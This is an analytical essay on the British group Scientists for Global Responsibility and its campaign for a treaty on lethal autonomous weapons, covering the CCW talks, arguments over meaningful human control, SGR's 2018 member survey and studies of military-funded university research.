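# Scientists for Global Responsibility's campaigning for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

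## What SGR is and how it joined the campaign against autonomous weapons

Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) is a small British membership organisation of scientists, engineers and other professionals who want science and technology to serve peace, social justice and the environment. One of its many causes is an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. SGR has published articles on military robots since 2007, and it published a briefing on artificial intelligence in 2018. It also belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations that leads the call for such a treaty.

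### Autonomous weapons and drones

A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives much the same definition in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, a popular name that Russell thinks is misleading. The definition depends only on what the weapon does, so a tank, a fighter jet or a ship could meet it, as Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* explains to student campaigners.

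Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition. Nobody sits aboard an American Predator, but a crew thousands of miles away watches through its sensors, chooses the target and decides to fire. Human Rights Watch (2014), using the military's own phrase, describes such a drone as having a person "in-the-loop". The aircraft may well fly itself for much of the journey, but it would be an autonomous weapon only if it were given the choice of whom or what to attack. Early writing on military robots, including some of SGR's, often failed to distinguish remotely piloted drones from autonomous weapons.

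### Origins and membership

SGR grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the early 1980s. In 1981 Mike Pentz, a physics professor at the Open University, advertised in New Scientist for a conference to found a scientific organisation against nuclear war. More than 100 people came, and they founded Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. A history written for SGR's twentieth anniversary describes what followed (Scientists for Global Responsibility, 2012). With the Cold War over and concern shifting to the global environment, Scientists Against Nuclear Arms merged with Electronics and Computing for Peace and Psychologists for Peace to form SGR at a conference in London on 21 June 1992. Many members of the older British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, which had voted to dissolve, also joined. Architects and Engineers for Social Responsibility merged into SGR in October 2005.

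SGR had about 750 members in late 2018, including 16% who were associates without a related profession. *Artificial intelligence* (Simms and Parkinson, 2018), a briefing SGR published that November, reports that about half the members were in natural sciences such as physics, chemistry and biology. Engineers and information technologists came next, and social scientists made up 10%. So the members are mostly technically trained, but most do not work in computing or robotics.

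Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) works in four fields: security and disarmament, climate change and energy, emerging technologies, and who controls science. Autonomous weapons relate to several of these fields but take up a modest share of its effort. SGR's list of affiliations, last updated in December 2024, includes eight peace and disarmament networks, one of which is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and thirteen environmental networks. The subjects of SGR's *Media releases* from 2024 and 2025 include the greenhouse gas emissions of international football and a proposed UN study of the effects of nuclear war.

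On the front of the 2018 briefing, SGR described itself as "part of the campaign awarded the Nobel Peace Prize 2017", and it repeated the claim in its fundraising letter, *SGR Appeal 2018*. The prize went to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, another coalition to which SGR is affiliated. It was unrelated to autonomous weapons, though readers could easily think otherwise because the briefing opens with them.

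### Early articles on military robots, 2007 to 2015

SGR came to the subject of autonomous weapons through its work on military funding of science. In January 2005 it launched *Soldiers in the Laboratory*, a report by its researcher Chris Langley on military involvement in British science. Langley noted that the Ministry of Defence provided over a third of the government's funding for research and development. He extended this concern to robotics in "Predators, drones and robofly", an article for SGR's winter 2007 newsletter.

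Langley's main complaint was that military sponsors were coming to dominate the field. American spending on unmanned aircraft stood at $360 million in 2001, and Langley expected it to pass $3 billion by 2010. Money on that scale could lock robotics into military designs, as Langley thought had already happened with nuclear reactors. About 50 British university engineering departments had also closed since 1994, which left fewer independent experts. Langley also worried that machines that "decide" to kill make errors of recognition and location, that wars promising few casualties become easier to start, and that cheap robots would appeal to oppressive regimes and terrorists.

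The article's main example, however, was a January 2006 strike in Pakistan by a Predator, which is a remotely piloted aircraft. The strike killed 18 people and missed its main target. Langley used "robotic" for anything without a pilot aboard. Langley called for public debate, stronger global management of the technology, and a shift of research towards uses such as clearing mines and helping people with disabilities, but did not propose a treaty.

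A year later, an outside author distinguished more clearly than Langley had between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey (2008), a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote "The grim reality of robots at war" for the winter 2008 newsletter. He noted that when a Predator destroyed a car carrying al-Qaida suspects in 2002, pilots 7,000 miles away made the decision. In his view, that raised only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike. He called robots that made their own decisions about killing "dangerous new territory".

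Sharkey doubted that such a robot could tell a weapon from a harmless object, and imagined a child in a war zone being killed because she had pointed her ice cream at a robot. He was also unconvinced by the US Army's interest in an "artificial conscience", because the number of moral problems in a battle among civilians could approach the infinite. He feared that military public relations would use the promise of ethical robots to quiet opposition to deploying crude ones. He expected autonomy to arrive piecemeal, with little warning. He called for international discussion and legislation on "how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots, but did not call for a ban.

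In 2011 David Hookes, a computer scientist at Liverpool University who sat on SGR's National Co-ordinating Committee, returned to the subject of drones in an article mainly about remotely piloted aircraft in Afghanistan and Pakistan (Hookes, 2011). By his account, even conservative estimates put non-combatants at a third or more of the dead. He questioned the legality of killing suspects outside a battlefield and objected to scientists supplying advanced weapons for use against some of the poorest people in the world. He mentioned autonomy only in passing, writing that two British aircraft from the arms company BAE Systems, Taranis and Mantis, were "said to be" capable of selecting targets. That description was open to dispute. Article 36, a British group that works to reduce harm from weapons, presented Taranis as a step towards autonomy in a picture caption in *UK should be at the forefront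 of international discussions*, but added that humans were expected to stay in the loop. Hookes's article is better evidence of SGR's concern with drones and with university research for the military than of an early campaign against autonomous weapons.

Sharkey's second piece, *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (Sharkey, 2011), is the most technical of the early articles. It appeared in a newsletter dated autumn 2011, though SGR's own list of publications gives January 2012. Sharkey wrote that humans still piloted every armed robot then in use, but he had counted 51 countries that had bought or were developing military robots. American plans since 2004 had described machines taking over in stages, first flying, including take-off, navigation and avoiding obstacles, and then selecting targets. A person would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", watching the machine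 carry out its decisions and perhaps able to call it off.

Sharkey then set out what a machine would need to obey the laws of war. A programmer can write the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", but it is useless without a precise definition of a civilian, and the Geneva Conventions contain none; they rely on soldiers' common sense. Sensors at the time could just about tell that something resembled a human. Even a perfect detector would not settle whether killing a particular enemy soldier was appropriate, and no known measure would let a computer weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Machine vision has improved enormously since he wrote in 2011, but his point about the missing definition does not depend on the quality of the sensors. He ended the article by asking readers to add their names at the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the expert group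 he chaired, which later co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

That campaign existed by 2015, and the next piece on SGR's site supported its demand outright. In July of that year, thousands of researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, a post for SGR's blog, Lucy Suchman (2015), an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, explained why she had signed. She was concerned about the gradual automation of one step in existing weapon systems, the identification of certain people as legitimate targets, rather than the walking robots shown in films. She argued that there was no basis for believing this step could be automated reliably, except for targets with a very specific signature, such as incoming missiles. She put remotely operated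 drones in a different class because a human makes the decision and can answer for it. She also argued for acting quickly, because investment and infrastructure build up around a technology and make it harder to undo with each year of development.

Of these five pieces, only Suchman's called for a ban, and she wrote as an outside academic explaining her own signature. The articles show that SGR had been publishing on the issue for eight years, but not that it ran an organised campaign in that period.

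### The coalition and SGR's place in it

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched in London in April 2013. Several of its founding organisations had worked on earlier bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021. The coalition seeks a treaty that keeps every use of force under meaningful human control, the campaigners' standard for how far a person must understand and direct a weapon.

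Membership of the Stop Killer Robots coalition grew quickly. According to its *Report on Activities 2018*, it had 68 member organisations in 29 countries in January 2017 and 100 in 54 countries at the end of 2018. *Statement on the Way Forward*, by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, then the coalition's coordinator, gave the figure as 87 in 49 countries in November 2018. By 2026 the coalition's *About Us* put it at more than 300 organisations in over 75 countries. The coalition credits much of the growth around 2018 to a programme of small grants, which paid for 69 national and regional projects in a single year.

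SGR was on the coalition's list of members by November 2018, but it is uncertain when it joined. Neither SGR's list of affiliations nor the Stop Killer Robots directory, which names SGR among the British members, gives joining dates. SGR was not among the five organisations that signed a joint letter from British members of the coalition to Philip Hammond, foreign secretary from 2014 to 2016. It may have joined later, or it may already have been a member but not signed.

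Joining did not in itself give SGR much influence. Under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021), staff process an application, a steering committee approves it, and the new member is added to the website and the internal mailing list. The steering committee also takes the coalition's main decisions. Its twelve members include Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Article 36, but not SGR.

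The position was similar in Britain, where the campaign's members work together as the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Amnesty International UK described it in 2020 as a group of 15 organisations. SGR had a named liaison, Nico Edwards, in 2023. But when the UK Campaign sent a letter in December 2021 as part of its lobbying over the UN talks, the five organisations on its steering committee signed it, and SGR was again absent. SGR is affiliated with both coalitions, but their actions are weak evidence of what SGR itself did. Its own account of its work in 2018 is consistent with a supporting role. It told donors that it had contributed to a new report on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not claim to have led any part of the international campaign.

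### How the Geneva talks work

The coalition has aimed much of its lobbying at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons judged to cause unnecessary suffering or to strike civilians indiscriminately. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty in Geneva since 2014. The treaty has separate protocols for different kinds of weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent. A ban on autonomous weapons would have been a sixth protocol, and in November 2018 Wareham asked states to adopt one by 2020.

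A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegations despite its name, discusses autonomous weapons and reports to the annual meeting of the convention's member states. That meeting decides whether the group continues, for how long and with what task. In 2017, for example, it extended the talks into 2018 and kept the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair, according to Stop Killer Robots' review of that year. Delegates would start to draft a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it) only if the meeting gave the group a mandate to negotiate. They would then have to agree on the text. Non-governmental organisations can attend and speak, but they have no say in the decisions.

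The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. No state has much reason to block continued discussion, but a government that dislikes the idea of a treaty can refuse a mandate to negotiate one or, if the mandate is agreed, reject the text.

In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on human control. Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea repeatedly dismissed calls for negotiations. At the annual meeting in November, more than 80 statements backed further talks, by Wareham's count, and no state opposed them, so the states agreed to keep talking. Wareham blamed the consensus rule, which she believed let a few governments block the majority. Her case was weaker for a complete ban, because the coalition itself counted only 28 states in favour at the end of that year, out of more than 120 in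 the convention. More states supported negotiating binding rules of some kind.

States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Objecting states can't block such a treaty, but they don't have to join it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is behind SGR's reference to the Nobel Prize, went through the UN General Assembly in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

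## Why SGR wants a ban, and what human control would require

SGR set out its case for a ban in the 2018 briefing by Andrew Simms, then its assistant director, and Stuart Parkinson, its executive director. The passage on weapons fills less than two pages and mostly concerns how autonomous weapons would affect war and peace in general, with little on how a machine might misjudge a particular target. A physicist from outside SGR addressed that problem in SGR's journal the following year.

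### The arguments of the 2018 briefing

Simms and Parkinson began with the Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy" of 2014, a plan to keep America's military lead through big data, autonomous systems and robotics. They likened its promise of clean, precise force to earlier promises about new weapons. Before 1914, strategists expected railways and quick-firing artillery to make wars short, because they judged new weapons by how armies had fought previous wars. They also expected the cost to end the fighting early. Instead the armies dug in and governments turned their economies over to war production. Air forces later expected bombing to bring rapid surrender, but the raids on London, Dresden and Tokyo brought far more destruction and many more civilian deaths. Simms and Parkinson thought the same overconfidence had helped prolong the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

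These examples are selective. In 1991 a coalition with much better technology drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks. Still, the argument depends only on governments overrating new weapons fairly often, and the examples support that. But it applies to any new weapon, so it gives no special reason to ban autonomous ones.

Simms and Parkinson shared Langley's worry that cheap armed robots would appeal to despots and terrorists, and thought that armed groups would inevitably acquire autonomous weapons once states deployed them widely. A drone linked to facial recognition could be used for assassinations, and a car bomb could set itself off when enough people were close by. They cited the treaty against chemical weapons as a precedent for a ban. In their account, the United States supported that treaty partly because it had come to see chemical weapons as a "poor man's weapon of mass destruction",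 more useful to its enemies than to itself. A powerful state might therefore accept a ban on autonomous weapons out of self-interest. A treaty would not bind armed groups, but it could stop the mass production of weapons that they would otherwise buy or steal.

The briefing warns, in two sentences, that friendly drones could be hacked and that drones programmed to attack a particular group would make many errors. Simms and Parkinson gave error rates for police facial recognition but not for weapons. In London, 98% of the Metropolitan Police system's identifications were false, and a system in South Wales produced 2,400 false matches in 15 uses. The software has improved since 2018, but false matches can still outnumber correct ones when few of the people scanned are targets. Suppose that 100 fighters are hiding in a town of 100,000 people, and that a machine recognises every fighter but wrongly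 flags 1% of civilians. It would flag about 1,000 civilians, or ten for every fighter.

The nuclear argument is about false warnings of attack. The United States and Russia kept hundreds of nuclear weapons on high alert, which left a president only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. False sensor readings, computer glitches and human error could already corrupt that warning, and Simms and Parkinson feared that malware using machine learning would make this worse. Disconnecting a system from the internet does not make it safe, as the Stuxnet virus showed in 2010 when it damaged isolated Iranian nuclear facilities. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave all these risks in place, but the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a closer connection. Loitering autonomous weapons could threaten a state's nuclear forces,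 and governments unsure whether those forces would survive could be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

Finally, Simms and Parkinson argued that people use artificial intelligence to outsource responsibility for choices that affect others, and that the powerful could use it to distance themselves from the results. They were discussing the technology in general, and compared this with failed outsourcing in transport and care homes. They did not say who would escape blame for an unlawful killing. Stop Killer Robots has since listed the possibilities as the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the machine itself.

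Simms and Parkinson concluded that states should ban the development and deployment of autonomous weapons, and asked the British government to support this. They were less clear about what the ban would cover. Their introduction said the international demand was for a moratorium, or temporary halt, and they later gave "armed drones" as an example of autonomous weapons without excluding those with human pilots.

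### Robots that learn

Finney (2019), a physicist at University College London, drew on a 2017 report by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, an advisory body to UNESCO. The commission distinguished deterministic robots from cognitive ones. A deterministic robot follows a program, so people can predict what it will do and trace responsibility for it. A cognitive robot learns from experience or from human teachers, and its programmers can only estimate its behaviour statistically. Finney wrote that a cognitive robot's behaviour is essentially random outside the environments it learned in, and could be catastrophic.

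Finney thought this made it hard to say who is responsible for what such a robot does. It also makes the other main duties in the laws of war harder to meet. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, but a commander can learn little from a good average test score about how the weapon will perform in a village that looks unlike the test scenes. Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. A commander can hardly estimate that harm without knowing what the weapon will attack.

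Finney's contrast is too sharp in one respect. Many AI systems stop learning after development, so the same input always produces the same output. Although these systems are deterministic, their designers often can't predict how they will respond to an unfamiliar scene. A weapon's predictability matters to a commander whether or not the weapon still learns in the field. Soldiers are also unpredictable but, unlike weapons, they can be punished by a court.

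The commission found that autonomous weapons lacked the technical ability to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality, and it held that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to kill to a machine. It went further than SGR's briefing by urging states to reconsider armed drones flown by remote pilots.

### What counts as meaningful human control

One way to deal with a weapon whose targets nobody can predict is to limit what it can do until somebody can predict them. Members of the UK Campaign set out two practical conditions in *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a response to British policy in 2022 on the website of the United Nations Association's British branch (UNA-UK). A person must control how long the weapon operates and over what area, because any judgement about who is nearby soon goes out of date. A person must also understand the weapon's target profile,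 the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, and know what else could match it.

Someone must also be answerable for the result. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, discussed this in evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he pointed out that naming somebody in advance is not enough, because a person who could neither understand the machine nor intervene would be a scapegoat. The operator therefore needs time to check and override the machine, and must not trust it too readily, as people often do when events move fast.

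Two cases show how the conditions work. The first is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships and can identify and fire at incoming missiles by itself, because a person would be too slow. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller (2016) wrote that commanders set it to "weapons free" only when fast, missile-like objects are almost certain to be hostile. The gun covers the area around one ship, for as long as the commander chooses. Few civilian objects look like an incoming missile, and the commander can be held responsible for switching the gun on. Used this way, it could meet the conditions. Leaving it on near busy civilian air routes would be much harder to justify.

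The second case is an imagined loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over a town looking for people to attack. The nearest real weapon Enemark discussed is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. The Harpy has limits on time and area, but Enemark still doubted that it was under meaningful human control, because it apparently can't always call off an attack if people come close to the radar. A munition that targeted people would be under even less human control. Its operator could confine it to one district for half an hour, but people would keep moving in and out. Its target profile might be a person holding a rifle, which doesn't show who that person is or why they have it. The operator would not know whom the munition was going to kill, so it would be hard to hold the operator fairly to account for the choice.

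Enemark thought the form of human control should depend on the setting. At sea or in the air, where there are usually few civilians, it might be enough for an operator to have a veto over attacks. Elsewhere the operator might have to approve each attack, and Enemark thought even this would be too risky in some places.

### From a ban to a treaty with two parts

The Phalanx is a problem for the demand in SGR's briefing because it is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, so a ban on all such weapons would include it. The coalition originally avoided this problem by aiming at a narrower class. UNA-UK (2018) described the coalition's goal as a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", meaning a ban before anyone had fielded them. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch told states in Geneva that requiring human control and prohibiting these weapons were "two sides of the same coin", provided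 that the control was truly meaningful.

By November 2021 the coalition had a more detailed proposal. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), Stop Killer Robots' guide for policy makers, proposed prohibiting systems that nobody can meaningfully control. These include weapons whose location and duration of use a person can't limit, and weapons whose triggers a person can't predict or understand. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but their users would have positive obligations to keep control of them.

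Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) also calls for a specific prohibition on systems that target people. The proposed treaty would cover any weapon that detects a target and applies force based on sensor readings, without an immediate human command. It therefore covers more weapons than the original proposal, including some that navies have used for decades, but would prohibit only some of the weapons it covers. A ship's gun could stay in service subject to rules, while the munition over the town would be illegal because it targets people, however tightly its operator limited the search.

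This change also deals with one of Enemark's complaints, that campaigning against "killer robots" had obscured the difference between weapons aimed at objects and weapons aimed at people. The coalition's proposal now depends on that difference.

### The case against a ban

In reply to a letter from the UK Campaign in late 2020, the Ministry of Defence suggested that autonomous weapons could "support compliance with International Humanitarian Law", and that a binding treaty would hamper legitimate technology. Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), a law student and campaigner with Amnesty International UK, described the exchange in SGR's journal. He or she called the choice between a treaty and legitimate technology a false dichotomy, because a well-drafted treaty could prohibit unacceptable uses and still permit others, such as robots that dispose of explosives.

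That example doesn't answer the ministry, because a bomb-disposal robot is not a weapon. The two-part treaty is a better reply, since it would let armed forces keep autonomous defences against missiles. But its prohibition on targeting people would also rule out any future machine that could identify enemy fighters more reliably than soldiers do. The campaigners and the ministry disagree on that point, and better drafting would not resolve it.

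Müller, a philosopher, made a fuller case against a ban. He argued that the laws of war already forbid any weapon that can't meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality, and that whether robots can meet them is an empirical question. His example was an aircraft that may attack anything in a stretch of ocean where the commander has good reason to expect only enemy warships. The commander has limited the area and knows what targets to expect there, which is much of what the campaigners ask for. Müller also wanted binding technical standards, and would have made it a war crime to build or distribute robots that failed to meet them. His position is quite close to the part of the coalition's treaty that would regulate weapons, and differs most from the treaty on weapons that target people. Even there, he expected that telling combatants from civilians would be very difficult for machines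 for some time.

Müller was less worried than the campaigners about responsibility. If an engineer builds a bridge with due care and an exceptional flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this. He thought society could also accept rare cases of this kind in war, where it is often impossible to assign responsibility anyway. Robots might even make it easier, because they could record everything they did. But the comparison holds only if such failures are rare, and Müller agreed that frequent gaps in responsibility would rule a weapon out. Finney's argument is a reason to expect frequent gaps, since war constantly puts machines in conditions unlike those they were trained in. A recording would help to show what a machine did, but it would not settle who was to blame if nobody could have predicted it.

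The remaining objection is about outcomes. Müller pointed out that robots do not rape or get angry, and that they can wait for the other side to shoot first. If they caused less unjust harm than soldiers, states might even have a duty to use them. Enemark found this appealing but replied that fewer wrongful deaths in each attack could still mean more deaths overall, if machines made conflicts more common or escalated them faster than people could follow. Enemark also argued that comparing machines with the worst human behaviour sets a low standard, which would fall further if soldiers behaved worse. People can also show mercy or refuse an order, which Enemark thought machines could not do in any moral sense.

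Müller accepted that autonomous weapons would make war somewhat more likely in the short run, but thought the same was true of remotely piloted drones and any other weapon used from a distance. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), by a group of machine-learning researchers, is more pessimistic and warns of more frequent wars even if the weapons cause fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do. Neither side can show much evidence, because both are forecasting.

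### Which arguments would survive more accurate machines

Greater accuracy would weaken the argument from misidentification more than the other arguments, and would make cases in which nobody is to blame less common. It would help less with proportionality, because better sensors would not provide a measure for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, which Sharkey found missing in 2011. Müller would leave that judgement to the commander before launch, which is reasonable for a gun on a ship but much less so for a weapon that makes a long search through a town.

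Greater accuracy would strengthen SGR's concern about proliferation, because an accurate weapon is more useful to an assassin or a dictator. Müller himself wrote that the consequences would "certainly be bad" if killer robots became cheap and easy to obtain. He wanted to prevent their spread, but did not explain how to do so while the major powers were building them. A hacked weapon would also be more dangerous if it rarely missed, and leaders with better weapons might be even more confident of a quick victory.

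Better sensors would not answer the moral objection to delegating killing either. Stop Killer Robots argues that a machine can't recognise a person as a human being, and that choosing victims by algorithm reduces them to data. This will persuade only people who think that how a decision to kill is made matters, apart from who dies. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths could accept an accurate machine. The 2018 briefing relies little on this objection or on the failings of current sensors, so technical progress has weakened its case less than it has weakened the claim that machines can't recognise their targets.

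### SGR's articles of 2025 and 2026

SGR's recent writing on artificial intelligence is mostly about regulation, energy and corporate power. In *Responsible AI*, Philip Inglesant (2025), an adviser to SGR's board, warned that safeguards were eroding. In *Polluter and cyber elites*, slides for an SGR conference that October, Parkinson (2025) included "automated weapons" among the businesses of a technology elite that profits from militarisation. He noted that technology companies had dropped earlier commitments to limit military work, and that attempts to update arms control for the new technologies had become "bogged down in negotiations". The slides add a commercial explanation for the growth of military AI, but do not repeat the call for a ban.

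In *The AI surge*, Inglesant (2026) called the growing military use of AI an especially important ethical issue and left it for a separate article. That article was not among the latest content on SGR's website in late November 2026, and SGR's *Emerging technologies* lists nothing from 2025 or 2026 specifically about autonomous weapons. The 2018 briefing therefore remains the fullest statement of SGR's own case.

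## SGR's survey of scientists and its articles on university research

The 2018 briefing also reported SGR's survey of its members and supporters about artificial intelligence, including autonomous weapons. Most of the later evidence came from outside authors writing in SGR's journal, and much of it concerned research at British universities.

### The 2018 survey

Eighty-two people replied. About 85% were members, which is just under one in ten of the membership, and the other 15% were supporters. Simms and Parkinson asked them how likely artificial intelligence was to go badly wrong in three uses. For autonomous weapons, 89% said the chance was high, 8.5% said it was medium, and two people said it was low. In total, 97% rated the chance medium or high, compared with 84% for driverless cars and 82% for digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The gap was wider for "high" ratings alone,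 which no more than 56% gave to either civilian use.

The respondents were pessimistic about AI in general, with 82% expecting it to create a dystopian future and 96% wanting more regulation. People with those views would probably see dangers in almost any use of AI, so the 89% figure means little by itself. Comparing the three uses is more informative, because the same people rated all of them and were clearly most worried about weapons.

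The sample was small and the respondents selected themselves. SGR attracts people who worry about the uses of science, and those with strong views on AI were presumably more likely to reply. The results therefore can't be generalised to all scientists, or even to the roughly 680 members who did not take part. Simms and Parkinson called the poll "an expert sounding", but they did not report how many respondents worked on AI or weapons.

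The wording may also have led respondents to give higher answers. They read in the introduction that AI was increasingly "being planned for and deployed", with autonomous weapons on the battlefield as an example, although people still disagreed about which existing weapons counted as autonomous. The question was only about failure and did not define it, so one respondent might have been thinking of a malfunction and another of a terrorist with a weapon that worked perfectly.

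The survey also did not ask whether states should ban the weapons. A respondent could see a high chance of disaster and still prefer strict rules to a ban, or think that Britain needed the weapons anyway. Simms and Parkinson did not claim that the survey showed support for a ban. When they called for one, they cited support among AI researchers. The survey is reasonable evidence that SGR's more engaged members shared its concern, but it does not show much more.

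### Building the components

In *Lethal and autonomous*, an article for SGR's journal, Peter Burt (2019) argued that the British government was developing the components of autonomous weapons, although it said that it had no intention of developing the weapons themselves. Burt worked for Drone Wars UK, which sits on the steering committee of the UK Campaign, and he based the article on the group's research.

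Burt expected autonomous weapons to emerge as new combinations of existing technology rather than as entirely new systems. He did not object to automating many of a drone's functions, but he was concerned about the "critical functions" associated with the use of force. He placed gathering and processing intelligence between the two, because the level of concern depends on what the information is for.

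One of Burt's examples was a research programme that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, funded and BAE Systems managed. It produced a system for high-flying drones to hand over targets to lower ones, a computer system to plan and manage swarm missions, and a drone that could land like a perching bird. Handing over targets is close to a critical function, while the ability to perch only improves the aircraft. Burt also used freedom of information requests to find military funding for related research at six universities, including work on autonomous systems at Cranfield and Loughborough and on ship-launched drones at Liverpool.

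None of this proves that the ministry was lying, since a government can pay for better sensors and swarm software without having decided to build a weapon that chooses its own targets. The ministry's denial was easy to make, because it defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent", which no existing weapon did. But Burt showed that the denial offered little reassurance, because if the parts are ready, a later government could change its mind and have a weapon fairly soon. He quoted Stuart Russell's estimate that a competent group could build a small armed autonomous drone, and that large numbers could be in the field within two years.

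Burt asked the government to support a treaty and to publish an annual report on the military AI research it funded. He also thought scientists could make a difference themselves, as Google's employees had when they pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video.

### Oxford and Edinburgh

Students took up the issue in September 2020, when the UK Campaign launched a programme to get universities to sign a pledge written by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Healy writes in *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign* that the campaign did not want to shut research down.

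Two of the students involved wrote about their own universities in SGR's journal. Manthorpe Rizatepe reported on Oxford, where a freedom of information request showed that the engineering department had received £129,000 from Rolls-Royce for Tempest, a planned combat aircraft with some autonomous functions. The university had received well over £100 million in a decade from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and companies with prominent arms businesses.

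The smaller figure is better evidence than the £100 million total, which includes money from Rolls-Royce and Airbus, companies that also do a great deal of civil work. Manthorpe Rizatepe acknowledged that a project's title often doesn't reveal what the project contributes to autonomous systems. The total shows that military companies rely on Oxford for research, but not how much of that research could help a weapon choose targets.

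Manthorpe Rizatepe suggested two remedies. A British university could sign a "civil clause" promising to do only civilian research, as 20 German universities have done since 1986. An easier option would be to ask particular funders to guarantee in their contracts that they would not use the results for autonomous weapons.

*Is the University of Edinburgh involved in research for autonomous weapons?* (Andrés Sánchez, 2022) gives a more specific example. Edinburgh leads a signal-processing project worth nearly £4.1 million over six years, as part of a research collaboration that the Ministry of Defence helps to fund. Its partners include BAE Systems, Leonardo and Thales. Andrés Sánchez inferred from the project description, which includes deep learning, that the results could help to detect, recognise and track targets. This is among the strongest examples in the articles because those are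 critical functions in Burt's sense and the project's purpose is clearly military.

A second, weaker example was a £2.6 million Edinburgh project on the governance of autonomous systems. Andrés Sánchez worried that it would favour lax rules, partly because its description mentioned no academics in law or ethics. But the UK Campaign's study, of which Andrés Sánchez was a lead author, describes the project as including researchers in both fields.

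### The UK Campaign's study of 13 universities

That study appeared in September 2022 and is by far the largest piece of evidence in this part of the campaign. The UK Campaign produced it, not SGR, but its seven contributors included Burt and SGR's liaison, Nico Edwards, and SGR's journal published a summary the following year.

For *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (2022), Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues examined 12 universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They chose these 13 because each had expertise in the relevant technology and known links to the Ministry of Defence and arms companies, so the sample was not meant to be typical of British universities. Between July 2021 and March 2022, student fellows searched the internet for relevant research, sent freedom of information requests and interviewed some researchers and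 university representatives. They listed 65 research programmes and graded each by the risk that its findings would one day help somebody build an autonomous weapon.

| Grade | Criteria | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Aims to contribute to weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming; could make weapons more automated; has funding from a Ministry of Defence agency or a contractor with a record in autonomous military technology | 17 |
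| Medium | Dual-use research in robotics, computing, sensors or a similar field, or work that might help to legitimise autonomous weapons | 34 |
| Lower | No immediately apparent military or dual-use application | 5 |
| Insufficient information | Too little public information to grade | 9 |

The headline figure of 65 is too high by the study's own criteria. Griffiths and colleagues described all 65 as at risk of contributing to autonomous weapons, but five had no apparent application of that kind and nine could not be graded, which leaves 51. The key findings also refer to relevant research at all 13 institutions, but the detailed list has no graded programme at University College London (UCL).

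Some of the 17 higher ratings are easy to defend. Engineers from BAE Systems worked with Cranfield on drones that could switch between two kinds of flight and operate in a swarm on "the battlefield of the future". The European Defence Agency paid €434,000 for another Cranfield project, in which swarming drones would allocate tasks among themselves.

Other cases are doubtful. The Alan Turing Institute was working on swarms of up to 100 robots that would need little human oversight. The stated purpose was disaster response, but the study rated the project as higher risk because the technology had obvious military uses and the partner was Thales, a defence company that has developed its own swarms. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but they don't establish a military purpose, which the criteria seem to require. At Imperial College London, a higher-risk project was extending software that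 simulates airflow to turbine blades, missiles, buildings and submarines. The software might improve a missile's shape but would not help the missile choose a target. A third project, at Warwick, used cameras to look for suspicious behaviour among airport passengers. The ministry's technology accelerator had funded it, and tracking people could well be useful in a weapon, but the project's declared purpose was airport security.

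The number of programmes at each university is not a good guide to its involvement either. Birmingham accounts for 20 of the 65 and Cambridge for only one, even though student activists estimated that Cambridge had received over £36 million from arms companies and government defence bodies in five years. Birmingham has a searchable database that names the main partner in each project, which must have made its research easier to find, and a university that published less could have appeared less involved.

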